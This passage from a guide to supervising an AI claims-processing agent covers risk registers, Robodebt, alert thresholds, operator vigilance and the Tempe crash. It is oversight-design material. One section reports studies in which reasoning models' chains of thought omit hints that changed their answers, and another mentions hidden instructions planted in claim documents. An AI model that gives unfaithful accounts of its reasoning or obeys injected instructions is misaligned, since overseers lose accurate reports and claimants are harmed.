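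| Faulty model update | The agent wrongly decides more than 2 of 100 claims with known answers (transfer of control) | The agent stops deciding claims and holds all payments; the operator takes over the queue | Operator | Hold at once; take over within 10 minutes | Install a faulty version on a copy of the system and rehearse the takeover |

The largest gap is in the wrongful refusal row. If the agent misreads one receipt, the refusal rate will hardly change, so travellers' requests for review need a separate row, with its own reviewer and time limit. That row should also include the number of refusals that reviewers reverse, because a rise in reversals would be a better sign of trouble than a rise in refusals.

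In the duplicate payment row, the reviewer sees only the cases that the payment system cannot resolve. For example, two sisters may take the same train on the same day and submit nearly identical claims. If the agent rejected every near-match, one of them would lose money. The register needs another row for the lost connection, because the same risk then requires a transfer of control. A risk should have several rows if its causes need different responses.

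The privacy officer's row differs because nobody can take back a letter once the wrong person has read it. The filter has to catch the error before the letter is sent, and the officer decides only what happens afterwards. She also needs to know how the filter can fail. It may detect a name or a claim number from another file but miss a sentence that describes that person's illness. If the agency cannot make the filter reliable enough, it could have the agent send standard letters with no free text.

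A faulty update should rarely reach the operator, because the agency can test a new version on old claims before installing it. The row covers faults that get past this test, including changes a supplier makes without notice. The agent should therefore decide the 100 known claims every morning before it opens the queue, even if no one has announced an update. Restoring the earlier version does not correct claims the faulty one has already decided, so the register should also name the person who must find and reopen them.

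### When the rule itself is wrong

In each of these rows, an error means a departure from the agency's rules. But a rule can itself be wrong, as it was in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which the government used from 2015 to 2019 to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. Robodebt was not an AI system, but its calculation is simple enough to show the problem clearly.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the scheme worked. It took a person's yearly income from tax records, divided it evenly across the year's fortnights, and compared the result with the income she had reported for each one. If the average was higher, she had to show that she had not under-reported. If she could not, the government demanded money back.

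Suppose a woman earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, when she received benefits. Her income for the year was $26,000, an average of $1,000 a fortnight. She truthfully reported no income for the fortnights without work, but the scheme would count $1,000 for each of them and calculate that she had been overpaid.

The arithmetic in that example is correct. A reviewer who checked the tax record, the division and the comparison would approve the debt, and so would a second reviewer. But the law based benefits on what a person actually earned in each fortnight. The Royal Commission that investigated the scheme found that it was flawed from the outset, often produced inaccurate results and did not comply with the Social Security Act.

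The government had tried the rule manually in 2015, according to the commission's overview, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces. Staff did the work instead of the automated system, but they still relied on the tax data to raise a debt if the person did not reply. The Australian Academy of the Humanities says more generally that staff following the same procedures could have made the same miscalculations, though more slowly and perhaps with more room for people to challenge them.

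Some readers have drawn the opposite lesson. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes a lawyer, Raymond Sun, who summarised the commission's key message as "There should have been a human in the loop". This is partly right. Before Robodebt, compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, required employers to give more specific payment information. These checks would have found many of the false debts.

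They would have found them, however, because they collected better evidence and did not depend on the average. A human reviewer helps with a bad rule only if she has the authority and time to depart from it. In 2017 a whistle-blower alleged that officers were not allowed to check the automated results against evidence people had already provided, according to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. Time was also short, since the original plan covered 866,857 possible overpayments, which would have taken about 43 years to review at the old rate of 20,000 files a year.

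Checking the rule before launch could have prevented the harm far more cheaply. In late 2014, government lawyers advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. Judging by the later pilot, about 60 per cent of the planned interventions would lead to debts that were probably inaccurate because they depended on averaging. The government went ahead with the scheme anyway, and eventually repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off $1.751 billion in debts.

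Outside scrutiny did not stop the scheme at the first opportunity. In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, concluded that the scheme was operating consistently with legal requirements. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that a senior public servant had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation. An independent reviewer therefore needs the original legal advice and test results, not just the agency's account of them.

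The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommends publishing business rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them, and considering a body with the power to audit automated decisions. It also recommends giving frontline staff better ways to report problems, and including in each new budget proposal a statement of whether the proposal needs a change in the law.

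A designer can apply this by giving the rule its own row at the top of the register. The risk is that the system does harm while following the rule exactly. The check takes place before launch and after every change to the rule, so it is separate from the conditions for monitoring, escalation and transfer of control. A lawyer and the official responsible for the policy should both have to approve the rule. Staff can test the rule by comparing its results with the full evidence for a sample of past claims.

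In the invented agency, a rule might spread each traveller's expected journeys evenly across the year and refuse claims above the weekly average. A student who travelled only in term time would lose money every term. Even if four careful officers checked her claims against the rule, they would confirm every refusal.

### Removing a measure that has no risk

Once the register is complete, the designer should also trace each measure back to a risk. Leveson and Thomas do something similar in STPA, where each constraint traces to a hazard and each hazard to a loss. A measure with no stated risk will probably be missing from the register, so the designer needs to list every approval, alert and sign-off in the agency's procedures, screens and rosters.

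Suppose the invented agency's procedures include the line "An officer confirms the day's payments at 5 p.m. (human in the loop)." No row mentions this check. The designer should find out what harm would become more likely if the officer stopped doing it, what she sees before she confirms, and what she can change. The agent issues payments throughout the day, so by 5 p.m. the money has gone and the officer cannot prevent any payment, whatever she sees.

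Before removing the step, the designer should check why it was introduced. It may have been meant to limit daily spending when officers issued the payments themselves. If overspending is still a risk, it needs a new row and an earlier control, such as a hold when the day's total reaches a set amount. If the law requires the step, the agency has to keep it and should record the law as the reason. A step that has never led to a rejection may still be needed, because some serious risks are rare.

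If the designer finds neither a risk nor a duty that justifies having an officer confirm the payments, the agency should remove the step. Confirming them might take half of the officer's day, enough time to review 30 escalated claims. The agency should also stop saying that these payments have a human in the loop, because the public would reasonably take that to mean an officer could stop one.

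## Deciding what a person must watch

Each monitoring row in the register describes something a person has to notice while the agent keeps working. The designer has to turn it into a number, a message or an alarm on the operator's screen. She can't show them everything, because an agent takes far more actions than a person can follow.

### How much happens between two looks

The best public measurements come from coding agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measures how long Claude Code, the company's coding agent, works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median was about 45 seconds. But the 99.9th percentile, which one stretch in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell slightly. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses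 about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Each user instruction in those sessions set off about 10 actions on average, and sometimes more than 100.

Both analyses of Claude Code cover sessions with a person at the keyboard, so they probably understate how long agents run in the background. In Digiday's *At S4 Capital’s Monks, agents can run autonomously, unsupervised for days*, an executive at a marketing company claims that its coding agents have worked for 36 to 48 hours without mistakes, but this is his own account, not a measurement. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that agents complete 46 per cent of its two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. Those hours are how long the task would take a person, not how long the agent runs.

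An agent that takes one action every five seconds takes 9 in 45 seconds, 540 in 45 minutes and about 26,000 in 36 hours. The invented agency's agent is twice as fast if each claim needs six actions. It takes 24 a minute, so an operator who looks at her screen every ten minutes has 240 to catch up on. Software therefore has to check the individual actions, and the operator should see the ones that fail a check, along with summaries of the rest.

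### Actions, runs and patterns

Some errors are recognisable in a single action. Others appear only in a whole run (all the steps the agent takes on one claim) or in a pattern across many claims. The designer should set the alert at the smallest of these levels where the error is recognisable, because software can report a bad action within seconds, while a pattern may take weeks to emerge.

The Digital Transformation Agency requires agencies to monitor each agent continuously (AGT.8.1 in its addendum). The notes suggest 13 practices, from watching for goal drift to setting alerts for high processor use, but do not rank them or specify who should watch what. *Why is alarm management an issue?*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, has a good test for shortening such a list. Every alarm should have a defined response, and the operator should have enough time to carry it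 out before things get worse. A claims officer can do nothing about high processor use, so that alert should go to a technician.

An action outside the agent's permitted scope is the simplest case. IMDA recommends blocking such actions in the tool itself instead of instructing the agent not to attempt them. The operator should still learn of a blocked attempt, because the agent may have misread its task or somebody may have hidden instructions in a claimant's document. In the invented agency, a single attempt to change a traveller's bank details would justify an alert. But if a technician had given the agent that permission by mistake, the change would go through without an alert, so it makes sense that the notes to AGT.8.1 include changes in authorisations among the things to monitor.

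A failed tool call usually matters much less. For example, the rail fare database times out, the agent tries again, and the second attempt works. Three failures in one run are more worrying, especially if a payment follows, because the agent may have guessed the fare. If the database fails on 20 claims in ten minutes, half the total for that period, the fault affects the whole queue and may call for handing over control.

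Drift is a gradual change in a system's results as its inputs, surroundings or model change. Criterion 130 of the technical standard requires agencies to monitor it against metrics they defined in advance. The choice of comparison matters as much as the metric. Suppose the invented agency's refusal rate starts at 10 per cent and rises by 0.2 percentage points a week. A screen that compared each week with the previous one would show almost no change, but after six months the agent would be refusing about 100 more claims a day. The screen should compare the current rate with the rate in a fixed period after launch, and with the same week a year earlier to allow for school terms.

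The notes to AGT.8.1 do not mention unequal outcomes between groups, which are also hard to detect in small numbers. Suppose 50 of the invented agency's daily claims come from one rural district, and the agent normally refuses 5 of them. By chance, it would refuse 9 or more about one day in 17. If the agency watched 20 such districts and set its alert at 9, it would get about one false alarm a day. Over a five-day week, the district sends 250 claims and the expected number of refusals is 25. Chance would almost never raise that to 45, an average of 9 a day. A weekly figure is therefore much more reliable, but some travellers may lose money for several days before anyone notices.

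A real difference between districts is a reason to investigate, but it does not prove that the agent is unfair. Rural bus drivers may issue fewer receipts, for example. The operator should compare similar claims from each district, such as journeys of the same length with the same evidence.

Refusal rates also leave out people who never claim. In the notes to Criterion 135, the Digital Transformation Agency suggests checking whether certain demographics are not using the system. If blind travellers could not upload their receipts, the invented agency's agent would have no claims from them to refuse, and the screen would look normal. To notice the problem, the invented agency would have to compare its claimants with the people entitled to the subsidy.

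### Why most alerts are false

Suppose 10 of the invented agency's 2,000 daily claims are seriously wrong. A detector catches 95 per cent of them but wrongly flags some of the 1,990 correct claims. The table shows an average day at two false-alarm rates, with the catch rate unchanged.

| | 5% false-alarm rate | 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims flagged | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Correct claims flagged | 99.5 | 19.9 |
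| Total alerts | 109 | about 29 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 9% | 32% |
| Average time between alerts | 4.6 minutes | 17 minutes |
| Officers needed to review them | 1.8 | 0.5 |

A detector that is "95 per cent accurate" in both respects is therefore wrong in about ten of every eleven alerts. There are 199 correct claims for every wrong one, so flagging even 5 per cent of the correct claims produces more alerts than all the wrong claims together. Even if the detector found all 10 wrong claims, the officers would still have to deal with 99 or 100 false alarms.

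Reducing the false-alarm rate to 1 per cent saves more than one officer's working day. But a stricter setting usually makes the same detector miss more wrong claims. The designer can sometimes avoid this by giving the detector better evidence, such as whether a train ran at the time on the ticket. IMDA also suggests having agents monitor other agents. A monitoring agent is another detector, so the agency needs to measure both of its error rates before relying on it.

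The number of alerts can be informative even when most of them are false. If a faulty update caused 200 wrong claims a day, the detector with the 5 per cent false-alarm rate would raise 280 alerts, of which 190 would be real. An officer who had spent months dismissing false alarms might dismiss these too. The screen should show the daily total beside its normal range, so that she can see the jump from 109 to 280 without opening any claims.

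### What an operator can handle

Refineries and chemical plants have dealt with this problem for decades. Two of their main references are EEMUA 191, a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, and ISA-18.2, an American standard. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) summarises their targets. In normal operation, each operator's console should produce about one alarm every ten minutes, because an operator takes about that long to assess a problem, correct it and see the plant recover. Two alarms in ten minutes is sub-optimal, and more than two is poor. More than ten counts as a flood, and the system should be in flood less than 1 per cent of the time.

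At a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, the invented agency's detector would raise 2.2 alerts every ten minutes, which is already poor. A 1 per cent rate would reduce this to 0.6. A rate of about 2 per cent would meet the target, but only if nothing else on that officer's screen raised alerts.

In September 1998, explosions at an Australian gas plant killed two people and injured eight. HPOG's *Alarm handling* notes that operators there routinely ignored alarms, which came at a rate of 300 to 400 a day, or an average of between two and three every ten minutes. Real alarms come in bursts, so this average is only roughly comparable to the invented agency's 109 alerts a day, but that rate could plausibly lead its officers to ignore alerts too.

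The target is hard to meet even in the industry that set it. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (2005) studied 37 consoles in refining and petrochemicals and found that only about a third met it. The IChemE Safety Centre advises other industries to adjust the figures to their own work. It took the figures from the third edition of EEMUA 191, which a fourth edition, *Alarm Systems* (2024), has since replaced. One alert every ten minutes is a reasonable starting point for the invented agency, because an officer who reviews 60 claims a day spends about eight minutes on each.

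The number of alerts during a fault matters even more than the average number. If the agent lost its connection to the register of past payments and raised an alert for every claim, the operator would receive 40 in ten minutes. Chemical Engineering, a trade magazine, warns that people can handle even ten alarms in ten minutes only for short periods, and only if they are simple. The system should combine the 40 alerts into one that identifies the lost connection.

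### Who gets which alert

Criterion 125 covers the remaining choices. Although monitoring itself is compulsory, the criterion only recommends that agencies define which information needs an alert, which alerts are critical in real time, the severity levels, the triggers for each level, and who receives the alert and how. But Criterion 129, which is compulsory, comes with an instruction to ensure that operators understand when, why and how to intervene, which they can hardly do without defined alerts.

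The standard's examples of severity levels are major, minor and warning. The invented agency might use them as follows, with a response added to satisfy HSE's test. The triggers are invented too.

| Trigger | Severity | Recipient and method | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt to change bank details | Major | Operator, by sound; security team, by SMS | Check the claim and its documents at once |
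| Fare database fails on 20 claims in ten minutes | Major | Operator, by sound; technicians, by SMS | Take over the queue |
| One district's weekly refusal rate is 6 points above normal | Minor | Operator, on screen | Check a sample within 2 hours |
| Overall refusal rate is 3 points above the launch period for a week | Minor | Operator and programme manager, by email | Find the cause within 2 days |
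| Fare database fails 3 times on one claim | Warning | Operator, in a list | Check the payment the same day |

The industrial standards suggest that about 80 per cent of alarms should be low priority, 15 per cent medium and 5 per cent high. At 50 alerts a day, the invented agency's operator would hear a high-priority alarm two or three times. If she heard it every few minutes, she could not tell which problem to deal with first.

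IMDA similarly suggests matching the response to the alert's priority, so that staff review low-priority alerts at a scheduled time, while a high-priority alert may halt the agent until a person has assessed it. Halting the agent goes beyond monitoring, so such alerts should go under escalation or transfer of control in the register.

Under AGT.8.2, agencies should also set up a "control tower", a central software layer that shows which agents are running, what they cost, what risks they create and whether they comply with the rules. It can keep audit trails and recommend or automate responses to incidents. It is most useful to an agency with many agents, where two teams might otherwise each assume the other was watching a shared tool.

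However, the control towers in the addendum are meant for business teams, system owners and governance staff, and a screen that served all of them would serve an operator poorly. She needs the few items she can act on, with the rest a click away. The screen should also show when it last received data, because if the feed failed, an operator could easily take the lack of alerts to mean that nothing was wrong.

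### Whether to trust the agent's reasoning

When an alert appears, the operator will want to know why the agent acted as it did. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, in a text called a chain of thought. Under AGT.1.3, the DTA suggests recording the agent's thinking this way, with prompts to "think step-by-step". IMDA also recommends logging the agent's plan and reasoning for users to check, but warns that a chain of thought may not faithfully explain what the agent did.

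Recent experiments support IMDA's caution. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions with added hints, and checked how often a model's chain of thought acknowledged a hint that had changed its answer. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for the worst model to 89.9 per cent for the best. Earlier tests found rates as low as 25 per cent for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Rates differ so much between models that an agency should test the one it uses.

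*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes this way of measuring faithfulness, arguing that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and that searching for particular words can mislead, since a model may mention a hint that had no influence on it. Its experiments used three fairly small models and general-knowledge questions, so they are weak evidence about an agent that handles claims. The objection also matters less to a claimant than to a researcher. If the agent refused her claim partly because of her postcode, an explanation that leaves out the postcode is inadequate, even if the rest is accurate.

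A model's thinking text can also differ from the explanation it gives the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines cases where a model acknowledges a hint in one but not the other. An agency should store both and label them separately, because keeping only the final explanation could lose the more revealing text. If the thinking text contains sensitive details, such as a claimant's illness, the DTA suggests using an auditable decision record for explanations instead.

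That record should consist mainly of things the agent did not write about itself. For each claim, the invented agency should log:

- the documents and data the agent received
- every tool call, with its result and time
- the versions of the model, its instructions and the payment rules
- the decision, the payment and any letter
- any alert, who saw it and what she did

IMDA adds that nobody should be able to delete the records of failures. With this log, an officer can tell that the agent never opened the second receipt, even if its chain of thought confidently describes it.

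The chain of thought is still worth searching for signs of trouble. If it contains a plan to skip the duplicate check, the operator should see an alert. But only the tool log can show that the agent made the check, since the absence of a plan to skip it is not evidence that it did.

Neither kind of log fully explains why the agent refused a claim. To find out whether the postcode mattered, staff can give a test version of the agent copies of the claim that differ only in postcode. They should run each copy several times, because the agent may give different answers to identical claims. If refusals are consistently more common for one postcode, the postcode affects the decision, whatever reasons the agent gives.

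## Keeping people attentive while they watch

An operator can miss a fault even with the right figures in front of her, because people are poor at watching for rare events. A more reliable agent makes this worse, since there are fewer faults to find and she has less reason to look for them. Psychologists have studied this disengagement since the Second World War, and designers who follow the notes to Criterion 36 have to plan for it.

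### Why people stop noticing

In 1943 the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its radar operators were missing German submarines, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. In his best-known test, people watched a pointer move round a clock face in small steps and reported each double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10 per cent in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review from the US National Academies, reports that in many later studies this decline, known as the vigilance decrement, was complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

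The effect also appears on displays that more closely resemble an operator's screen. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, tested 52 people for two hours on a screen with 16 targets, each labelled with letters and numbers. A label changed ten times every half hour, and people took longer to notice the changes as the session went on.

Researchers still disagree about what changes during a watch. The operator may become worse at telling wrong claims from correct ones, she may want stronger evidence before she reports a claim as wrong, or she may stop looking for a while. Signal detection theory separates the first two explanations by measuring sensitivity, her ability to tell the claims apart, as d′ = z(H) − z(F). H is the share of wrong claims she reports, and F is the share of correct claims she reports by mistake. The function z converts each share into a distance from the middle of a normal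 curve, in standard deviations.

Suppose an operator in the invented agency starts by reporting 84 per cent of wrong claims and 16 per cent of correct ones, which gives a d′ of about 2. If she reports 69 and 7 per cent half an hour later, d′ is still about 2, and she is missing more errors only because she has become stricter about what she reports. If the later figures are 69 and 31 per cent, d′ has halved, and she has become worse at telling wrong claims from correct ones.

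*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) traces this dispute to 1963, when two research teams reached opposite conclusions. A 1995 analysis by See and colleagues pooled 138 test conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity fell in the vast majority of them. Thomson and colleagues later objected that people in such tests make so few false reports to begin with that the number can hardly fall further, so stricter reporting can look like a loss of sensitivity. Other researchers have disputed this argument, and a reanalysis of one large study found evidence of lapses, in which people failed to respond at all, rather than lower sensitivity.

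Klein and Feltmate think attention declines for several reasons at once, which seems the safest assumption for a designer. An operator who has become too strict about what counts as an error needs to know how many errors there really are, while one who has stopped looking needs an interruption or a rest. A clearer display would help an operator who can no longer tell errors from correct output.

Rarity also makes people more likely to miss a signal. Baddeley and Colquhoun (1969), whose experiment Klein and Feltmate also describe, showed people a row of six discs every 2 seconds. Between 2 and 36 per cent of the rows contained a slightly larger disc, and people reported a smaller share of the larger discs when those discs were rarer.

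Wolfe and colleagues found a similar effect in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), in which people looked for tools in pictures that resembled baggage X-rays. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) largely removed the effect by letting people correct their last answer, which suggests that many noticed the tool just after pressing the wrong key. Van Wert and colleagues (2009) used harder, more realistic images and found that people still missed rare targets even when they could correct themselves.

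Only 0.5 per cent of the invented agency's claims are seriously wrong, so if an operator opened claims at random, errors would be rarer than the rarest tools in Wolfe's study. If she opened only the claims flagged by a detector with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, about a third would be seriously wrong. A better detector therefore saves her time and probably helps her recognise the errors she sees.

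An attentive operator may still not understand what the system is doing. Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied this loss of situation awareness in a simulated navigation task, giving people different amounts of help from an expert system. After the system failed, people who had relied on full automation took longer to decide than those who had worked manually, and they had understood the situation less well. These effects were smaller with intermediate levels of automation.

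Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983), an essay about industrial plants, explains why this is hard to avoid. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then ask the same people to watch the machine and handle whatever the designers could not automate. Operators lose practice at the ordinary work but must take over when the work is unusually difficult. An officer who has not decided a claim for a year will struggle to notice that the agent is deciding claims badly.

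### People who supervise AI agents

Studies of how people oversee AI in real settings are only beginning, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). In one of the more detailed laboratory tests, *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each and an AI agent to write the code. The code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed a set of basic checks in two, and passed the checks but contained a hidden mistake in the other two. The participants knew that the checks did not cover every requirement.

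They found and fixed the hidden mistake in only 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Asking an operator whether she is sure would therefore reveal little about whether she has missed a mistake.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed a hidden mistake in 12 of 24 cases when it came in the next task, but in only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The samples were small and the tasks varied in difficulty, though the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. If this holds more widely, an operator who has just dealt with a serious alert may become less watchful again within a few uneventful claims.

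Skill in the underlying work helped. Advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of the hidden mistakes and beginners fixed 17 per cent, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. This fits Bainbridge's argument and suggests that an agency should choose operators who know how to decide claims, even if they have used few AI tools. However, the participants checked one finished piece of code at a time, which is closer to a reviewer's job than to watching a queue for a long time.

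### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated Volvo test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) had fitted the car with an experimental driving system, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if it failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives the sequence of events almost to the second.

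The car had been on public roads for 39 minutes, and the operator's account was streaming a television show throughout. While the car was moving, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. One of these glances lasted 26.5 seconds. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet recorded no interaction. She looked down again about 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it.

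The car's sensors had detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, it did not use her earlier movements, so it failed to predict her path. It identified an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact. ATG was concerned about false alarms, so it had designed the system to delay braking for 1 second in such a case. The system did not alert the operator when the delay began, and an alert sounded only 0.2 seconds before the impact.

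The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to react and prevent the crash. An alert 1.2 seconds before impact would have been too late. About 19 minutes before the crash, the car's operator had taken control within 3 seconds of a warning that the system was disengaging. A warning soon after the sensors first detected something might therefore have given her just enough time, but a car that sounded an alarm for every unidentified object would give many false alarms.

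ATG had a camera pointed at the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the videos. When they did, it was usually because someone had reported a possible offence. Between April 2017 and February 2018, these checks identified 18 operators who had broken the phone ban. ATG dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had looked at this operator's videos before the crash, and ATG had rewarded her for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

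ATG had also removed other protections. About five months before the crash, it reduced the crew from two people to one, which allowed it to run more cars. The remaining operator had to watch the road and record unusual events on a tablet. ATG's system also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, its braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

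The NTSB blamed the crash mainly on the operator's failure to watch the road, with ATG's poor supervision as a contributing cause. It called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people monitor a reliable system too little. The stream began before the car reached a public road, so the vigilance decrement does not explain her distraction well, and a shorter shift would not have helped. A likelier influence is that she had already completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode.

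### Remedies that raise detection

**Shorter watches** have been studied the longest. Mackworth found that a half-hour break, or even a telephone call, could reduce or remove the vigilance decrement, but that urging people to pay attention had no effect. Klein and Feltmate report that in a later experiment with a similar clock, a 30-second interruption every 5 minutes markedly reduced both the missed signals and the slowing of responses. A change of task is therefore likely to help officers more than an email reminding them to stay alert.

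After the crash, ATG limited time in the driver's seat to 4 hours per shift, with a compulsory break after 2 hours. This may reduce fatigue, but most of the decline in attention would have occurred long before the break. The invented agency could rotate its four officers every half hour, so that each had 90 minutes of other work between watches. But one officer would always be watching, so the agency would lose a quarter of its review capacity, or 60 claims a day. It should assign someone to watch only for conditions that an alert cannot cover.

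**Artificial threat images** make rare targets more common. In baggage screening, software inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag, then tells the screener whether she found it. Laboratory evidence supports both the added targets and the feedback. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people detect a larger share of signals when signals are frequent, and that those who train with frequent signals do better even when signals later become rare. Feedback on performance could also reduce Mackworth's decrement.

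There is weaker evidence of the same benefit with AI agents. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after the first three tasks, and the share of hidden mistakes they fixed rose from 28 to 51 per cent. Every participant saw their results, so the study had no comparison group, and practice may explain some of the rise.

The hypothetical agency could mix a few fake claims in with the real ones an operator checks. The fakes need to resemble real errors, or she will learn to spot fakes rather than real errors. The system also has to remove them before payment and promptly show her which claims were fake, so that she doesn't spend an hour looking for a traveller who doesn't exist. Using fake claims to measure her performance is a separate task with stricter requirements.

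**Active tasks** have had mixed results. Jerison (1963) asked people to watch three displays at once, and their detection began to fall from the first signal. Adams and colleagues used between 6 and 36 sources of signals and found little or no decline over several hours, although people still missed many signals. Other experiments suggest that a little mental work helps, but that detection declines over time again when the work exceeds a low optimum.

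The task should therefore be small and involve the thing the operator is supposed to watch. The tablet in the Tempe car did not meet this requirement, because an operator had to look away from the road to use it. In the invented agency, an officer could decide one or two claims herself during each watch, before seeing the agent's decisions. This would also maintain the skill she would need in a takeover. Answering general emails would keep her busy but take her attention off the screen.

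### Remedies that mostly show that someone is there

The simplest attention check is a button that the operator has to press every few minutes. This shows that somebody is at the desk, but people can learn to press it without thinking. A check is more informative if it measures how quickly the operator responds. In the experiment with 30-second interruptions, people also had to respond to flashes of light. They detected the most clock signals, and made the fewest false reports, when they were responding fastest to the flashes.

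Measuring mouse and keyboard activity could be worse than not checking attention at all. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people spent 62 per cent of the time not typing in tasks where they fixed the hidden mistake, compared with 43 per cent in tasks where they missed it. They may have been reading or thinking. An agency that treated a pause in typing as a lapse in attention would interrupt its most careful officers, and others would soon learn to move the mouse just to appear active.

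Cameras that track the operator's gaze suit driving better than office work. After the crash, ATG installed a camera that sounds a chime and sends a report to a supervisor when the person in the driver's seat looks away from the road for several seconds. Such a camera could have exposed the Tempe operator's glances within minutes. The NTSB said the camera and a second operator in the car began to address the problem, but it gave no figures for how much detection improved.

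A driver who looks at the road may still be thinking about something else. For a claims officer, it is unclear even where she should be looking, since she may turn from the main screen to read a receipt on another one. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded eye movements with smart glasses and took heart and breathing measurements with a watch, but neither reliably showed whether a person would catch the mistake. An agency that used these devices would collect intimate data about its staff and learn very little from it.

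Alerts that grow stronger until someone answers make it harder for an operator to overlook a problem the software has found, but they don't help the operator find one it has missed. People detect louder signals more often, and longer ones too, up to about 4 seconds. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that they also do better when they can both see and hear a signal. This evidence comes from simple laboratory signals, so it supports the principle of strengthening alerts but doesn't show how loud an office alarm should be.

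If such an alert is often false, an officer may silence it just to stop the noise. Pressing "acknowledge" should therefore stop the sound but leave the alert open until she has recorded what she did. The alert should also go to someone else after a set time, because a louder sound won't help if the officer has left the room.

### A procedure for the invented agency

1. **Find the quiet stretches.** The designer should look through the alert log for periods in which the operator had nothing to answer. With the better detector, alerts come every 17 minutes on average. If they arrive at random, about nine gaps a day will last longer than 20 minutes. The detector with the 5 per cent false-alarm rate would leave only one or two such gaps, so a reduction in false alarms makes this step more important.

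2. **Choose a signal of disengagement.** After 20 minutes without an answered alert, the screen could ask a short question about the queue, such as which region has the highest refusal rate this hour. The operator has to look at the figures to answer. There would be about 13 questions a day, or 6 to 7 minutes of work if each took 30 seconds. The signal would be a wrong answer, no answer, or a response much slower than that officer's own average. Comparing her with her colleagues would be less fair, because some people simply read more slowly.

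3. **Choose the response.** One slow answer should lead to a change of officer at the next convenient moment, with no reprimand. If slow answers cluster at the same time of day, the agency should change the roster. An unanswered question needs a faster response, because nobody may be watching at all.

4. **Set the time limit.** The designer should start from the damage the agency is prepared to correct. If an undetected fault made 10 per cent of decisions wrong, the agent would make 12 wrong decisions in 30 minutes, at 4 claims a minute. If the agency accepts no more than 12, the 30 minutes must include the wait before the question as well as the wait for an answer. A question after 20 minutes therefore leaves 10 minutes for someone to respond.

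The invented agency could divide those 10 minutes like this:

| Time without an answer | What the system does |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | Sounds an alert at the operator's desk |
| 4 minutes | Calls a second officer, who can take over the watch |
| 6 minutes | Holds all payments above $200 |
| 10 minutes | Holds all payments and refusal letters, but goes on preparing decisions |

The last two steps must work without an officer, since the Tempe car relied on its operator when she was not looking. The agency might exempt small fares for next-day hospital trips. When an officer returns, she should check a sample of the held decisions before releasing them.

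Finally, the register should name a manager who reads the record of missed questions every week and can change the roster. ATG's cameras had recorded its operators for months, but hardly anyone watched the videos.

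## Deciding which actions and cases must wait for approval

Escalation doesn't depend on an operator's attention. A designer can write an approval rule for any condition she can state exactly in advance, such as a payment above a certain amount. Deciding whether to escalate a claim that only looks doubtful requires a different method, one that estimates how likely the agent is to be wrong.

IMDA suggests requiring approval for four classes of action: high-stakes actions, irreversible actions, atypical behaviour, and anything beyond the limits that users set for themselves. Decisions that the law reserves for a person are a fifth class. The designer must turn these classes into triggers before software can apply them. IMDA's examples of irreversible actions include making payments and sending communications. Every claim in the invented agency ends with a payment or a communication, so applying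 these examples literally would mean holding every claim for approval.

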